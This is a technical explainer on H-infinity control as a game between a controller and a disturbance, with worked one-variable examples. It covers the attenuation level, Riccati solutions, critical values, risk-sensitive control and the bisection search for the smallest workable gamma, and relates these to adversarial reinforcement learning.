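# Setting the adversary's strength: the attenuation level in H-infinity control games and its counterparts in adversarially trained agents

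## The game between a controller and a disturbance

H-infinity control is a method for designing feedback controllers that keep a system near its target under the worst disturbance the designer is prepared to consider. The method treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game. The game is only a device for calculating the worst case, since a disturbance such as a gust of wind has no intentions. The designer sets the opponent's strength through the attenuation level γ (gamma), and a lower γ makes the disturbance stronger. Researchers who train artificial agents against learned adversaries have to make the same choice by other means, such as capping how hard the adversary can push.

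### A system, a cost and a feedback law

Take a drone that should hover over a mark on the ground. Its state x is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as its offset from the mark and its velocity. The control u is the push from the rotors and the disturbance w is the push from the wind. In a linear system the next state is a weighted sum of all three:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

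Here t counts time steps, and the matrices A and B hold the weights. Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, use this form and charge the controller a quadratic cost. Leaving out a separate charge on the final state, it reads:

J = Σₜ (xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ)

The first term penalizes deviation from the target, the second penalizes control effort, and the matrices Q and R set their relative weights. When the state and the control are single numbers and Q = R = 1, the cost is x² + u² added up over time.

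A feedback controller computes u from the measured state. The simplest feedback law is u = −Kx, where K is a fixed matrix of gains. Substituting this law into the system equation gives the closed loop, xₜ₊₁ = (A − BK)xₜ + wₜ, which is stable if the state decays to zero once the disturbance stops. For example, if a drone's state is a single number that follows xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, the law u = −kx gives xₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)xₜ + wₜ. Once the disturbance stops, each step multiplies the state by 1 − k, so the loop is stable for any k between 0 and 2.

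### Signal energy and the H-infinity norm

The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared values over all time steps, and its energy norm, written ‖w‖ for a disturbance w, is the square root of that sum. Control theorists measure the damage on the same scale by stacking the weighted state and the weighted control into one output signal z, so that ‖z‖² equals the cost J. The H-infinity norm of a stable closed loop is the largest ratio ‖z‖/‖w‖ that any disturbance of finite energy can produce when the system starts at rest on its target. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1989) instead defines the norm as the peak amplification over sine-wave inputs of all frequencies, and cites the standard result that the two definitions agree.

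Suppose the one-number drone has k = ½ and the wind gives a single push of size 1. The offset runs 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the cost adds up to 5/3. If the same push instead continues for a long time, the offset climbs toward 2, where the correction u = −1 cancels the wind. At that offset, each step adds 2² + 1² = 5 to the cost and 1 to the wind's energy. The ratio of the two totals approaches 5, the largest ratio any disturbance can produce in this loop, so the H-infinity norm is √5, or about 2.24.

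With k = 1, the offset equals the previous push. Each unit of disturbance energy then produces exactly 2 units of output energy, whatever the pattern of the wind, so the norm is √2, or about 1.41. This controller does slightly worse than the first against a single gust (2 versus 1.67) but far better against a steady wind (2 versus 5). H-infinity control ranks controllers by their worst case, so k = 1 ranks higher.

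That preference hurts performance when the wind turns out to be mild. Karapetyan and colleagues measure this as regret, which is how much worse the controller performs than one that knew every disturbance in advance. Their upper bound on the regret grows with the distance between the disturbance that occurs and the worst case the controller planned for.

### From a bound to a game

Suppose the designer picks a γ and requires ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ for every disturbance w. Four steps turn this requirement into a game, and *Interplay Between Game Theory and Control Theory* (2020) sets out essentially the same steps.

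1. Square both sides: ‖z‖² ≤ γ²‖w‖² for every w.
2. Move everything to the left: ‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖² ≤ 0 for every w.
3. An inequality that holds for every w holds for the worst one, and the reverse is also true. So the maximum of the left side over w must not exceed zero.
4. The designer is free to choose the controller, so the question becomes how low the best controller can bring that maximum.

The result is a minimum over controllers of a maximum over disturbances, with the payoff

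J_γ = J − γ² Σₜ ‖wₜ‖².

In this zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. The disturbance's payoff is the cost it causes minus γ² times the energy it uses, so a higher γ penalizes each unit of energy more. Control theorists call the game "soft-constrained" because this penalty discourages large disturbances but sets no limit on their energy.

In the drone example, let γ² = 3. With k = 1, each unit of wind energy adds 2 to the wind's payoff and the γ² term subtracts 3, so the payoff is highest, at zero, when there is no wind, and the bound holds. With k = ½, a steady wind adds almost 5 per unit of energy and the γ² term still subtracts 3, so a stronger or longer wind can raise the payoff without limit. This controller fails the bound at this γ, although k = 1 meets it. Below the optimal attenuation level γ*, every controller fails in this way.

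### Saddle points and the value of the game

Control theorists look for a saddle point, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems*, Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings write the condition as f(u\*, w) ≤ f(u\*, w\*) ≤ f(u, w\*), where f is the payoff, u minimises it and w maximises it. The payoff at the saddle point is the value of the game.

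If the one-number drone starts at an offset of 1 and γ² = 3, the saddle point consists of the control u = −0.82x and the wind w = 0.27x, which always pushes outwards. Both rules come from a Riccati equation, a quadratic equation in a matrix. The value of the game is 1.82. If the wind drops to zero while the controller keeps its rule, the payoff falls to 1.73, which is worse for the wind. If the controller switches to k = 1 while the wind keeps its rule, the payoff rises to 1.92, which is worse for the controller.

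Whether a game has a saddle point depends on how the designer limits the disturbance. Consider a single move with cost (u + w)² + u², where the controller chooses u to minimize the cost and the disturbance w is chosen between −1 and 1 to maximize it. If u is chosen first, the best choice is u = 0, the worst disturbance is then w = ±1, and the cost is 1. If w is chosen first, the controller's best response is u = −w/2, and the worst-case cost is ½. Because the two costs differ, there is no saddle point. If the designer removes the limit on w and instead subtracts 3w² from the cost, both orders of play give zero, and there is a saddle point at u = w = 0.

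With a hard cap, the payoff is the cost alone, which curves upwards in w, so the most damaging disturbance is always at the limit the cap sets. Subtracting a large enough multiple of w² instead makes the payoff curve downwards in w, with a single peak. Karapetyan and colleagues state more generally that, for a finite number of steps, a large enough γ makes the payoff strictly convex in u and strictly concave in w, and a saddle point exists. Mannini and colleagues point out that with a hard cap, the answer generally depends on who moves first. They have the controller move first and find that the optimal controller for a linear system can be nonlinear when the system starts far from its target.

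### The same game in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning finds a feedback law by trial and error. An agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy, which corresponds to the controller in control theory, is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects. Later rewards usually count for less, because each further step multiplies their weight by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) note in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* that reward and action in reinforcement learning correspond to cost and control in control theory, with the sign of the reward reversed.

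A second agent turns the problem into a zero-sum Markov game. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and the two actions. The protagonist, the agent being trained for the task, tries to maximise a reward that the adversary tries to minimise. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) writes this game in terms of costs, with a "user" and an adversary who act at the same time, and seeks a saddle-point pair of policies, "if exists". The control game above is the special case with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and a penalty on w², where a condition on γ guarantees a saddle point. That guarantee does not extend to a drone with realistic aerodynamics and neural networks for both policies.

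That 2025 paper, like many on reinforcement learning, uses γ for the discount factor, so "γ = 0.99" in a training recipe usually sets how heavily the agent weights future rewards, not how strong its adversary is. Below, γ refers only to the attenuation level, and "discount factor" is written out.

### Four ways of limiting the adversary

An adversary with no limit wins trivially, since a strong enough wind defeats any drone. Designers impose limits of four kinds.

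| Limit | What the designer sets | Wind on a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A charge per unit of the adversary's effort, subtracted from its payoff | The wind may blow as hard as it likes but pays γ² per unit of energy |
| Budget | A cap on total energy, or on average power | The wind has a fixed supply for the whole flight and may spend it in one violent gust |
| Force limit | A cap on the size of the adversary's action at each time step | No gust exceeds 5 newtons, but the wind may blow at 5 newtons throughout |
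| Perturbation radius | The largest distance by which the adversary may shift an action, an observation or a transition probability | The position sensor may be wrong by up to half a metre |

Penalizing the disturbance and limiting its size are closely related. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) describes γ as the analogue of a Lagrange multiplier, which is the penalty rate at which a player who is free to exceed a limit chooses to stay within it.

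A force limit allows a steady breeze throughout an endless flight, but a limit on total energy rules it out because the breeze's total energy is unlimited. In a companion paper, *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II* (2026), Mannini and Rawlings argue that the force limit usually fits physical disturbances better. Under a total energy limit, what the disturbance may do now depends on how much energy it has already used, and the worst case is an opponent who saves energy for the most damaging moment, which weather and sensor noise do not do. The argument is good for wind but much weaker when the adversary is a trained policy, because such a policy can learn to save energy if it observes how much is left.

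### Origins

Game-theoretic versions of the disturbance problem appeared in the early 1960s. According to Mannini and Rawlings, Gadzhiev treated the case of a total energy budget and Stikhin the case of a separate limit at each step, and Dorato and Drenick then introduced the ideas to Western readers. The work stalled because differential game theory was immature and the early attempts lacked sufficiently general methods for constructing a controller, according to Başar and Bernhard (2008) in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*. Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, restarted the subject with a different approach, posing disturbance attenuation in terms of frequency responses, for disturbances known only to belong to some set. His example was audio equipment, which has to cope with any of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz. The solutions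 of the early 1980s required heavy computation and produced complicated controllers. At the end of the decade, Doyle and colleagues replaced them with simple formulas built on two Riccati equations, and remarked that the same equations arise in linear-quadratic games. Başar and Bernhard (1991), in *H∞-optimal control and related minimax design problems*, gave the game approach a book-length treatment. In 2005, Morimoto and Doya brought the idea to reinforcement learning by modelling uncertainty as an adversarial agent playing against the controller. Zhang and colleagues note that this early work lacked theoretical analysis, and they describe its 2017 successor, by Pinto and co-workers, as an empirical study in which training alternates between the two agents.

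## What a given gamma allows, and what fails below the smallest workable value

At a fixed γ the game either has a finite value, and one equation yields both the best controller and the worst disturbance, or it has none. The algebra is shorter in continuous time, so this section replaces the step-by-step drone with a system whose single state x changes at the rate

x′ = ax + u + w.

The cost is the integral of x² + u² over time, and the payoff is again the cost minus γ² times the energy of w. When the system is left alone, an offset shrinks if a = −1 and grows if a = +1, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a palm.

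### The Riccati equation at a fixed γ

The usual route to the solution is to complete the square, and Stan (2009), in *H∞ optimal control*, gives a short version of it. Take a number P, still to be chosen, and follow the quantity Px² as the state moves. Its rate of change is 2Px(ax + u + w). Adding the running payoff x² + u² − γ²w² and collecting terms gives

(2aP + 1 − P² + P²/γ²)x² + (u + Px)² − γ²(w − Px/γ²)².

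Now choose P so that the first bracket is zero:

2aP + 1 − (1 − 1/γ²)P² = 0.

This is the Riccati equation of the game. If the state starts at x₀ and eventually dies away, integrating over time leaves

payoff = Px₀² + ∫(u + Px)² dt − γ²∫(w − Px/γ²)² dt.

The controller makes the positive integral zero by playing u = −Px, and the disturbance makes the negative one zero by playing w = Px/γ². The payoff is then Px₀², the value of the game. If the state does not decay to zero, the payoff also includes the term −Px² at the final time. When P is positive, this term can only lower the payoff, so a controller that plays u = −Px keeps the payoff at or below Px₀² whatever the disturbance does.

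For a system with many states, x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw, and the quadratic cost with weights Q and R, the same steps lead to a matrix equation. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, gives it in a form equivalent to

AᵀP + PA + Q − P(BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²DDᵀ)P = 0,

with the strategies u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx and w = γ⁻²DᵀPx. The bracket holds the difference between what the control can do to the state and what the disturbance can do at its current price. In the one-number system this difference is s = 1 − 1/γ², and the solution is

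P = (a + √(a² + s))/s.

At γ = 1, where s = 0, the equation has no squared term and its solution is P = −1/(2a), which is positive only when a is negative.

The quadratic equation has two roots, and Stan's criterion for choosing the one that solves the game is that the loop must be stable both without a disturbance and under the worst one. With the root given above, the state under the worst disturbance follows x′ = −√(a² + s) x and decays to zero. For a = −1 and γ = 0.8, the roots are 0.60 and 2.95. Choosing 2.95 would instead make the state grow exponentially under the corresponding "worst" disturbance.

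Committing to a fixed rule is riskier for the disturbance than for the controller, whose guarantee still holds. Bernhard reports Mageirou's result that an infinitely long game can have the value given by P even though the disturbance's rule is not an equilibrium strategy. In the unstable system with a = +1 and γ = 2, the rules are u = −3.10x and w = 0.77x. If the controller stops acting while the disturbance follows its rule, the offset grows exponentially. The damage accrues at x² per unit time and the charge on the disturbance at 2.40x², so the payoff falls without limit. A disturbance that plans to stop at some distant date avoids this loss and can still get arbitrarily close to Px₀², so the value of the game is unchanged.

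### From the ordinary regulator to the critical value

As γ goes to infinity, the term P²/γ² vanishes and the worst disturbance goes to zero. This leaves the Riccati equation of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the controller that minimizes the cost when there is no adversary. Helmersson notes this limit for the measured-state problem in *Robust Multivariable Control*, and Doyle and colleagues note its counterpart for controllers that work from noisy measurements.

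When γ falls, P stays the same or rises. A smaller γ lowers the penalty on the adversary's disturbance, so the payoff of every pair of strategies stays the same or rises, and so does the best controller's worst case. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove the matrix version of this result in discrete time in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*.

The table shows both systems as gamma falls to each one's critical value. The controller's gain equals P. The decay rate, √(a² + s), is how fast the state decays under the worst disturbance. The norm is the H-infinity norm of the resulting loop, and the last column is the nominal cost of bringing an offset of 1 back to the target.

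| System | γ | P (gain) | Decay rate under the worst disturbance | H-infinity norm | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = +1 | ∞ | 2.41 | 1.41 | 1.85 | 2.41 |
| a = +1 | 2 | 3.10 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 2.53 |
| a = +1 | 1.1 | 12.0 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 6.59 |
| a = +1 | 1.01 | 102 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 51.5 |
| a = −1 | ∞ | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| a = −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| a = −1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
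| a = −1 | 0.707 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

A lower γ also lets the controller tolerate larger errors in the model. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) uses a standard result, the small-gain theorem. By this theorem, a loop with a norm below γ stays stable under any stable modelling error whose norm is at most 1/γ. The controller designed for a = +1 at γ = 2 therefore still stabilises the system if the true a is 1.5, because the missing 0.5x acts like a disturbance with a gain of one half.

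At large γ, this tolerance adds little to the nominal cost. Lee and colleagues bound the extra nominal cost, relative to LQR, from above and below by quantities proportional to 1/γ⁴. Their bounds also depend on how easily the inputs move the system's states, and they find the smallest increases in systems that are uniformly easy to control. In the unstable example, lowering γ from 4 to 2 raises the extra nominal cost from 0.006 to 0.11, a factor of about 18, which is close to the factor of 16 that 1/γ⁴ scaling predicts. Near the critical value, this scaling no longer predicts the increase. At γ = 1.01 the unstable system's nominal cost is 21 times its value under LQR, while the stable system's is only a fifth higher than under LQR even at its critical value.

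### Runaway gain and lost stability

The two systems fail in different ways. Consider first the unstable one under a steady wind w. A gain k stabilizes it only if k exceeds 1, and the offset then settles at w/(k − 1), where the control has to push with kw/(k − 1). That push is always stronger than the wind, because it must overcome the system's own tendency to drift as well. Per unit of disturbance energy, the cost is

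(1 + k²)/(k − 1)² = 1 + 2k/(k − 1)².

This ratio falls toward 1 as k grows but never reaches it. So γ* = 1, no controller attains it, and the gains keep growing as the designer moves γ toward 1.

For the stable system the same ratio is (1 + k²)/(k + 1)². Its minimum is ½, at k = 1, so γ* = √½ ≈ 0.707, and the controller u = −x attains it. The gain stays finite at γ*, but the worst disturbance, w = 2x, instead cancels the loop's decay. The state equation becomes x′ = −x − x + 2x = 0, so an offset never decays. For any lower γ the number under the square root is negative and the Riccati equation has no real solution.

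A designer can't rely on the gain alone to warn that γ is near its critical value. With a = +1, the gain is already five times the LQR gain when γ is 10 percent above the critical value. With a = −1, the gain is still only 0.89 at γ = 0.71, which is less than half a percent above the critical value. In that case, the decay rate under the worst disturbance is an earlier warning sign, since it has already fallen from 1.41 to 0.66 by γ = 0.8.

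Doyle and colleagues provide the general language for both failures. They put the coefficients of the Riccati equation into one larger matrix, the Hamiltonian matrix, which for the game above is

H = [ A, γ⁻²DDᵀ − BR⁻¹Bᵀ ; −Q, −Aᵀ ].

The method computes P from the eigenvectors that belong to the stable eigenvalues of H, by dividing the lower half of the vectors by the upper half. This requires that no eigenvalue lie on the imaginary axis, called the stability property, and that the upper half be invertible, called the complementarity property. In the one-number systems, the eigenvalues are ±√(a² + s). With a = −1, they meet at zero when γ reaches 0.707, and the stability property fails. With a = +1, they are ±1 at γ = 1, well away from the axis, but the upper entry of the eigenvector is zero, so the complementarity property fails.

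Just below γ = 1, the equation for a = +1 has real solutions again, but they are all negative. A negative P cannot describe the game, because the adversary can guarantee a payoff of at least zero by applying no disturbance. Finding a real solution numerically is therefore not enough to show that γ is workable, and the designer must also check its sign.

Colonius, Fabbri and Johnson (2006), in *On non-autonomous H∞ control with infinite horizon*, extend the distinction to systems whose coefficients change with time. They define a second threshold, at or below γ*, above which the solutions of the Hamiltonian equations split cleanly into growing and decaying ones. For a = +1 that threshold is 0.707 and γ* is 1; for a = −1 the two coincide. When γ* is larger than the second threshold and every pattern in the coefficients keeps approximately recurring, they argue that no linear feedback meets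 the bound at γ* itself. When the thresholds coincide, the problem may or may not be solvable at γ*. Their solvable example is the system with a = −1. They report that periodic coefficients can make the problem unsolvable at γ*, and they construct a system with almost periodic coefficients for which two different controllers work at γ*. A designer who needs a guarantee should therefore keep γ strictly above γ*.

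Helmersson links runaway gain to problems that are badly formulated because some control effort is unpenalized or some measurement is free of noise. The unstable example fully penalizes control, but its controller measures x exactly. Suppose the controller instead measures y = x + v, where v is sensor noise that counts toward the disturbance's energy. Bernhard's theorem for this case adds a second Riccati equation, for a matrix Σ that describes the estimation problem, and a coupling condition that the largest eigenvalue of ΣP must stay below γ². In the one-number systems the two equations are identical, so Σ = P and the condition reduces to P < γ. For a = −1, this raises γ* only from 0.707 to 0.732. For a = +1, it raises γ* from 1 to 2.73, which makes the guarantee almost three times weaker, but the gain no longer runs away, and the best controller in the limit simply multiplies the measurement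 by −2.73.

Breakdown can also occur at a workable γ if the controller's gain changes, as it does when an algorithm learns the gain by small improvements. Take a = +1 and γ = 2. From an offset of 1, the worst-case payoff is 3.10 for the best gain, which is also 3.10, and 3.49 for the LQR gain, 2.41. At k ≈ 2.22 the norm of the loop equals 2 and the worst-case payoff is 4.86, and for any smaller gain it is infinite. Zhang and colleagues identify this jump as the main difficulty for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a controller step by step to lower its cost. The ordinary LQR cost climbs to infinity as a gain approaches the edge of stability, so a learner that takes small steps and keeps lowering the cost never crosses that edge. The H-infinity cost stays finite up to the point where the norm reaches γ, so lowering it in small steps doesn't guarantee that the learner stays below that limit.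 Zhang and colleagues prove that two of the three methods they study, natural policy gradient and Gauss–Newton, nevertheless keep the norm below γ throughout learning.

### Why the payoff has no limit below γ*

By definition, no controller keeps the value finite when γ is below γ*. A scaling argument based on little more than linearity shows how a disturbance can make the value grow without bound.

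1. Fix a γ below γ* and choose any linear controller. If it does not stabilize the system, a small push is enough to make the cost infinite.
2. If it does stabilize the system, the norm of the loop exceeds γ. Otherwise this controller would keep the payoff finite at values below γ*, which contradicts the definition.
3. Some disturbance w of finite energy therefore produces, from rest, an output with ‖z‖ > γ‖w‖. Its payoff δ = ‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖² is positive.
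4. Multiply this disturbance by a number c. The loop is linear, so the output also grows by the factor c, and the payoff becomes c²δ. As c grows, the payoff passes every bound.

If the system starts away from its target, the payoff gains extra terms that grow at most in proportion to c, so c²δ still outgrows them. A stabilizing linear controller's worst-case payoff from rest is therefore either zero or infinite.

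The drone with k = ½ failed in this way at γ² = 3, although a better controller would have worked. For a = −1 and γ² = 0.4, even the best controller, u = −x, fails. A long steady wind of strength 1 adds 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 to the adversary's payoff per unit time, and a wind of strength 10 adds 10.

The scaling step does not apply to a nonlinear controller, which might react disproportionately to large disturbances. Even so, allowing nonlinear controllers does not lower γ*. Bernhard defines γ* over all controllers, linear or not, that act only on past and present measurements, and arrives at the same Riccati conditions.

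### Finite games and conjugate points

The damage a disturbance causes takes time to exceed the penalty on the disturbance. A short enough game can therefore have a finite value at a γ too low for an infinite-horizon game.

In a game of finite length, P depends on the time remaining, τ. It starts at the penalty on the final state, which is zero here, and changes with τ at the rate 2aP + 1 − sP². For a = −1 and γ² = 0.64, P rises and levels off at 0.60, the value in the table. Bernhard notes that the solution for the game of infinite length is in general the limit of the finite-length solution as τ grows.

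With γ² = 0.4 the equation becomes

dP/dτ = 1 − 2P + 1.5P².

The right-hand side never falls below one third, so P cannot level off, and once P is large the squared term dominates. P is 0.55 with one time unit remaining, 0.90 with two, 1.77 with three and about 9.9 with three and a half. It reaches infinity at τ = √2(π/2 + arctan √2) ≈ 3.57, which control theorists call a conjugate point. A game shorter than 3.57 units still has the finite value Px₀², and the rule u = −P(τ)x attains it, with a gain that changes over time.

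The permitted game length depends strongly on how far γ lies below its critical value. At γ² = 0.49, just under the critical ½, the solution stays finite for 14.6 time units, compared with 1.2 at γ² = 0.2. For the unstable system at exactly γ = 1, the solution is P = (e^(2τ) − 1)/2. It is finite for every finite τ but grows without bound, so every finite-horizon game has a value but the infinite-horizon game does not. At γ² = 0.9, the solution diverges after 1.87 time units. Below γ*, both systems therefore fail in the same way, with a Riccati solution that diverges in finite time, although they behaved differently as γ approached γ* from above.

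Feedback allows longer games. If the controller must fix all its actions in advance, the control term drops out of the Riccati equation. Bernhard shows that a saddle point between two such fixed plans exists exactly when the resulting equation has a solution for the whole game. With a = −1 and γ² = 0.4, that solution goes to infinity after 1.84 time units, rather than the 3.57 it takes with feedback. In an endless game with the same a, the critical γ is 1 for fixed plans and 0.707 with feedback.

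The game can still have a saddle point when P becomes infinite. Bernhard describes an exceptional case, the "even" conjugate point, where P is infinite for an instant but positive definite on both sides. The feedback gain diverges there, but along the path the controller produces, the state shrinks fast enough to keep the product of gain and state finite, so a saddle point still exists. The example above has an ordinary conjugate point. Past 3.57 units, the formula for P returns from minus infinity and the game has no finite value. Başar and Bernhard's proofs for the continuous-time problem also rely on results about conjugate points, which they give in *Conjugate Points and Existence of Value* (2008).

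### The condition in discrete time

A discrete-time game can fail in a way that a continuous-time game cannot. For the linear system of the first section, Lee and colleagues show that some controller keeps the game finite if and only if the discrete Riccati equation has a positive semidefinite solution P for which γ²I − P is positive definite. When P is a single number, the condition is 0 ≤ P < γ².

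The upper bound comes from a single move. Let y = Ax + Bu be the state that would follow without a disturbance. The disturbance picks w to maximize

(y + w)ᵀP(y + w) − γ²wᵀw,

where P prices everything that happens afterwards. If γ²I − P is positive definite, this expression peaks at w = (γ²I − P)⁻¹Py. If P exceeds γ² in some direction, one push in that direction causes more future damage than it costs, and a push twice as large causes four times the profit. The disturbance does not have to build anything up over time.

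In continuous time, a brief push cannot do this. A push of strength w that lasts for a short time h moves the state by wh, so the part of the damage that grows with w² is of order h². The penalty on the push is of order h, which is larger when h is small enough. That is why P can reach 102 at γ = 1.01 in the table above, even though γ² is only 1.02.

For the one-number drone of the first section, P is 1.62 at γ = ∞, 1.82 at γ² = 3 and 1.97 at γ² = 2.1. As γ² falls to 2, P rises to 2, so γ² − P shrinks to zero and the game breaks down. The controller's gain approaches 1 as this happens, so the breakdown again can't be predicted from the gain. γ* for this system is therefore √2, which confirms that the controller with k = 1, whose norm was √2, could not have been improved.

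### Risk-sensitive control and "neurotic breakdown"

The same equations arise in a problem with no opponent at all. In risk-sensitive control the disturbance is ordinary Gaussian noise, and the controller minimizes an average that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Cui and colleagues use the average, per unit of time, of

2γ² log E[exp(C/(2γ²))],

where C is the total quadratic cost and E denotes the expected value. For large γ this is close to the expected cost plus the variance of the cost divided by 4γ², so a lower γ means a stronger aversion to variable results. Jacobson proposed the exponential criterion in 1973. Whittle, in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (1981), showed that the optimal control remains linear, and extended to this criterion the standard principle by which a controller can treat estimation and control as separate tasks.

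The link to the game takes a few lines. Consider one step with a single noise variable w of variance 1, whose probability density is proportional to exp(−w²/2). The expected value is then proportional to

∫ exp( [C(w) − γ²w²]/(2γ²) ) dw.

The bracket is the payoff of the game. The penalty γ²w² comes from the bell curve, which makes large gusts improbable. If the bracket curves downwards in w, the integral is finite and equals a constant times the exponential of the bracket's maximum over w. The constant does not depend on u, so the same controller minimizes both the integral and the worst-case payoff. Working backwards from the last step extends the argument to any number of steps. If the bracket curves upwards, large gusts add so much to the integral, despite being rare, that it is infinite for every u.

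*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) states the equivalence formally for every γ above γ*. Cui and colleagues show that the risk-sensitive controller and the game's controller have the same gain and cease to exist at the same critical value, although the two problems give that gain different objective values. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the finite-horizon version for disturbances planned in advance, where the objective is undefined once the combined payoff is no longer concave in the whole noise sequence.

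Whittle interpreted this breakdown psychologically. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023) follow his later essay, *Risk Sensitivity, a Strangely Pervasive Concept* (2002), in describing a risk-averse controller as behaving as if a "phantom other" were choosing the noise against it. Whittle used the term "neurotic breakdown" for what happens at a critical degree of risk aversion, when the controller's pessimism overrides all its information about the statistics of the noise and its expected disutility is infinite whatever it does.

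The notes illustrate it with a single move. The controller shifts an object from x to x − u, noise of variance Σ is added, and the cost is half of Ru² plus half of S times the squared final offset. With risk aversion θ, the best move is

u = Sx/(S + R − θΣSR).

The expected value becomes infinite at θ = 1/(ΣS), where the integrand stops being concave in the noise. The notes place the breakdown at a larger value, θ = (1/S + 1/R)/Σ, where this formula diverges. With R = S = Σ = 1, the true breakdown comes at θ = 1 and the formula diverges at θ = 2. At θ = 1 the formula gives u = x, a finite move that cancels the offset exactly. The one-number drone's gain also approaches 1 at its breakdown, so in both examples someone who waited for the gain to diverge would notice the breakdown too late.

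The Stanford course slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* state the multi-step condition in the same terms. Every policy has infinite cost if W⁻¹ − θP fails to be positive definite at even one step, where W is the covariance of the noise. When W is the identity matrix and θ = 1/γ², this is the discrete-time condition on γ²I − P. The slides also show the effect of moderate risk aversion in a chain of linked states where only the last state's final position and the control effort count toward the cost. Raising θ from 0 to 1.25 increases the expected cost from 0.320 to 0.335 and cuts its standard deviation from 0.387 to 0.354. Raising θ further to 2 increases the expected cost to 0.386 but reduces the standard deviation only to 0.348.

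## Finding the smallest workable gamma by bisection

The one-number systems above have a simple formula for γ*, but most systems with many states do not. Doyle and colleagues point out that their conditions for a workable γ don't give γ* explicitly, so a designer has to search for it to whatever accuracy the job requires. They compare this to finding the most a matrix can stretch a vector. Checking whether the stretch stays below a given γ takes a finite number of arithmetic operations, but computing the largest stretch requires iteration.

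Bisection works because a controller that keeps ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ for every disturbance also meets the bound for every larger γ. Every value below γ* therefore fails and every value above it passes, so each test shows whether to search above or below the value tested.

### The procedure

*Algorithms for H-Infinity Optimization* (Megretski, 2004) describes how the MATLAB function hinfsyn searches for the smallest workable gamma. The user supplies a lower bound, an upper bound and a tolerance, and the program halves the interval between the bounds until its length is within the tolerance.

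1. Bracket γ* between a value that fails the test and a value that passes.
2. Test the midpoint.
3. If the midpoint passes, make it the new upper end. If it fails, make it the new lower end.
4. Repeat until the gap between the ends, relative to their size, falls below the tolerance.
5. Design the controller at the upper end, which lies slightly above γ* and has passed the test.

Any stabilizing controller gives an upper limit for the bisection, because γ* cannot exceed that controller's norm. For a = −1, the LQR controller has a norm of about 0.77, so any γ above that will pass the test.

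When a = −1 and the state is measured exactly, the Riccati equation has a suitable solution if 2 − 1/γ² is positive. This expression is −2 at γ = 0.5 and 1 at γ = 1, so the bracket from 0.5 to 1 is valid.

| γ tested | 2 − 1/γ² | Result | New bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.222 | passes | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | −0.560 | fails | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | −0.116 | fails | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 0.71875 | 0.064 | passes | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |
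| 0.703125 | −0.023 | fails | 0.703125 to 0.71875 |

Four more tests narrow the bracket to the interval from 0.7070 to 0.7080, which contains the exact value of 0.7071. Nine halvings reduce the original width of 0.5 to 0.00098, and each further decimal digit takes three or four more halvings.

A designer can skip some of these tests by computing the norm of each controller found. The controller for γ = 0.75 has a gain of 0.68 and a norm of 0.720, so the upper end of the interval can drop straight to 0.720.

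### The test at a single γ

When the controller measures the state exactly, γ passes if the game's Riccati equation has a stabilizing solution P that is positive semidefinite.

For the unstable system, a = +1, a search that skipped the sign check introduced above would continue down to 0.707 and miss the true γ* of 1. At γ = 0.9, for example, the Hamiltonian matrix has the real eigenvalues ±0.87, and the equation has a stabilizing solution, P = −7.99. According to Doyle and colleagues, a controller built from such a solution would hold the amplification below γ but would not stabilize the system. Here the controller would be u = 7.99x, which pushes the state away from the target. The formula for the loop's amplification gives values below 0.9 at every frequency, yet any offset grows exponentially.

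Controllers that work from noisy measurements y = Cx + v must also pass the estimation and coupling tests introduced above. Doyle and colleagues prove that a controller with a norm below γ exists if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The game's Riccati equation has a stabilizing, positive semidefinite solution P.
2. The estimation equation, AΣ + ΣAᵀ + DDᵀ − Σ(CᵀC − γ⁻²Q)Σ = 0, has a stabilizing, positive semidefinite solution Σ.
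3. The spectral radius of PΣ, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below γ².

Doyle and colleagues note that P, Σ and the spectral radius of their product all decrease as γ rises, so the three conditions together still fail below some value of γ and hold above it.

They also argue that the third condition will usually fail first as γ falls. If P grows without bound as γ approaches some value, the product PΣ normally exceeds γ² before γ reaches that value. This happens in both one-number systems when the sensor reads y = x + v, which is why sensor noise raised γ* for both above.

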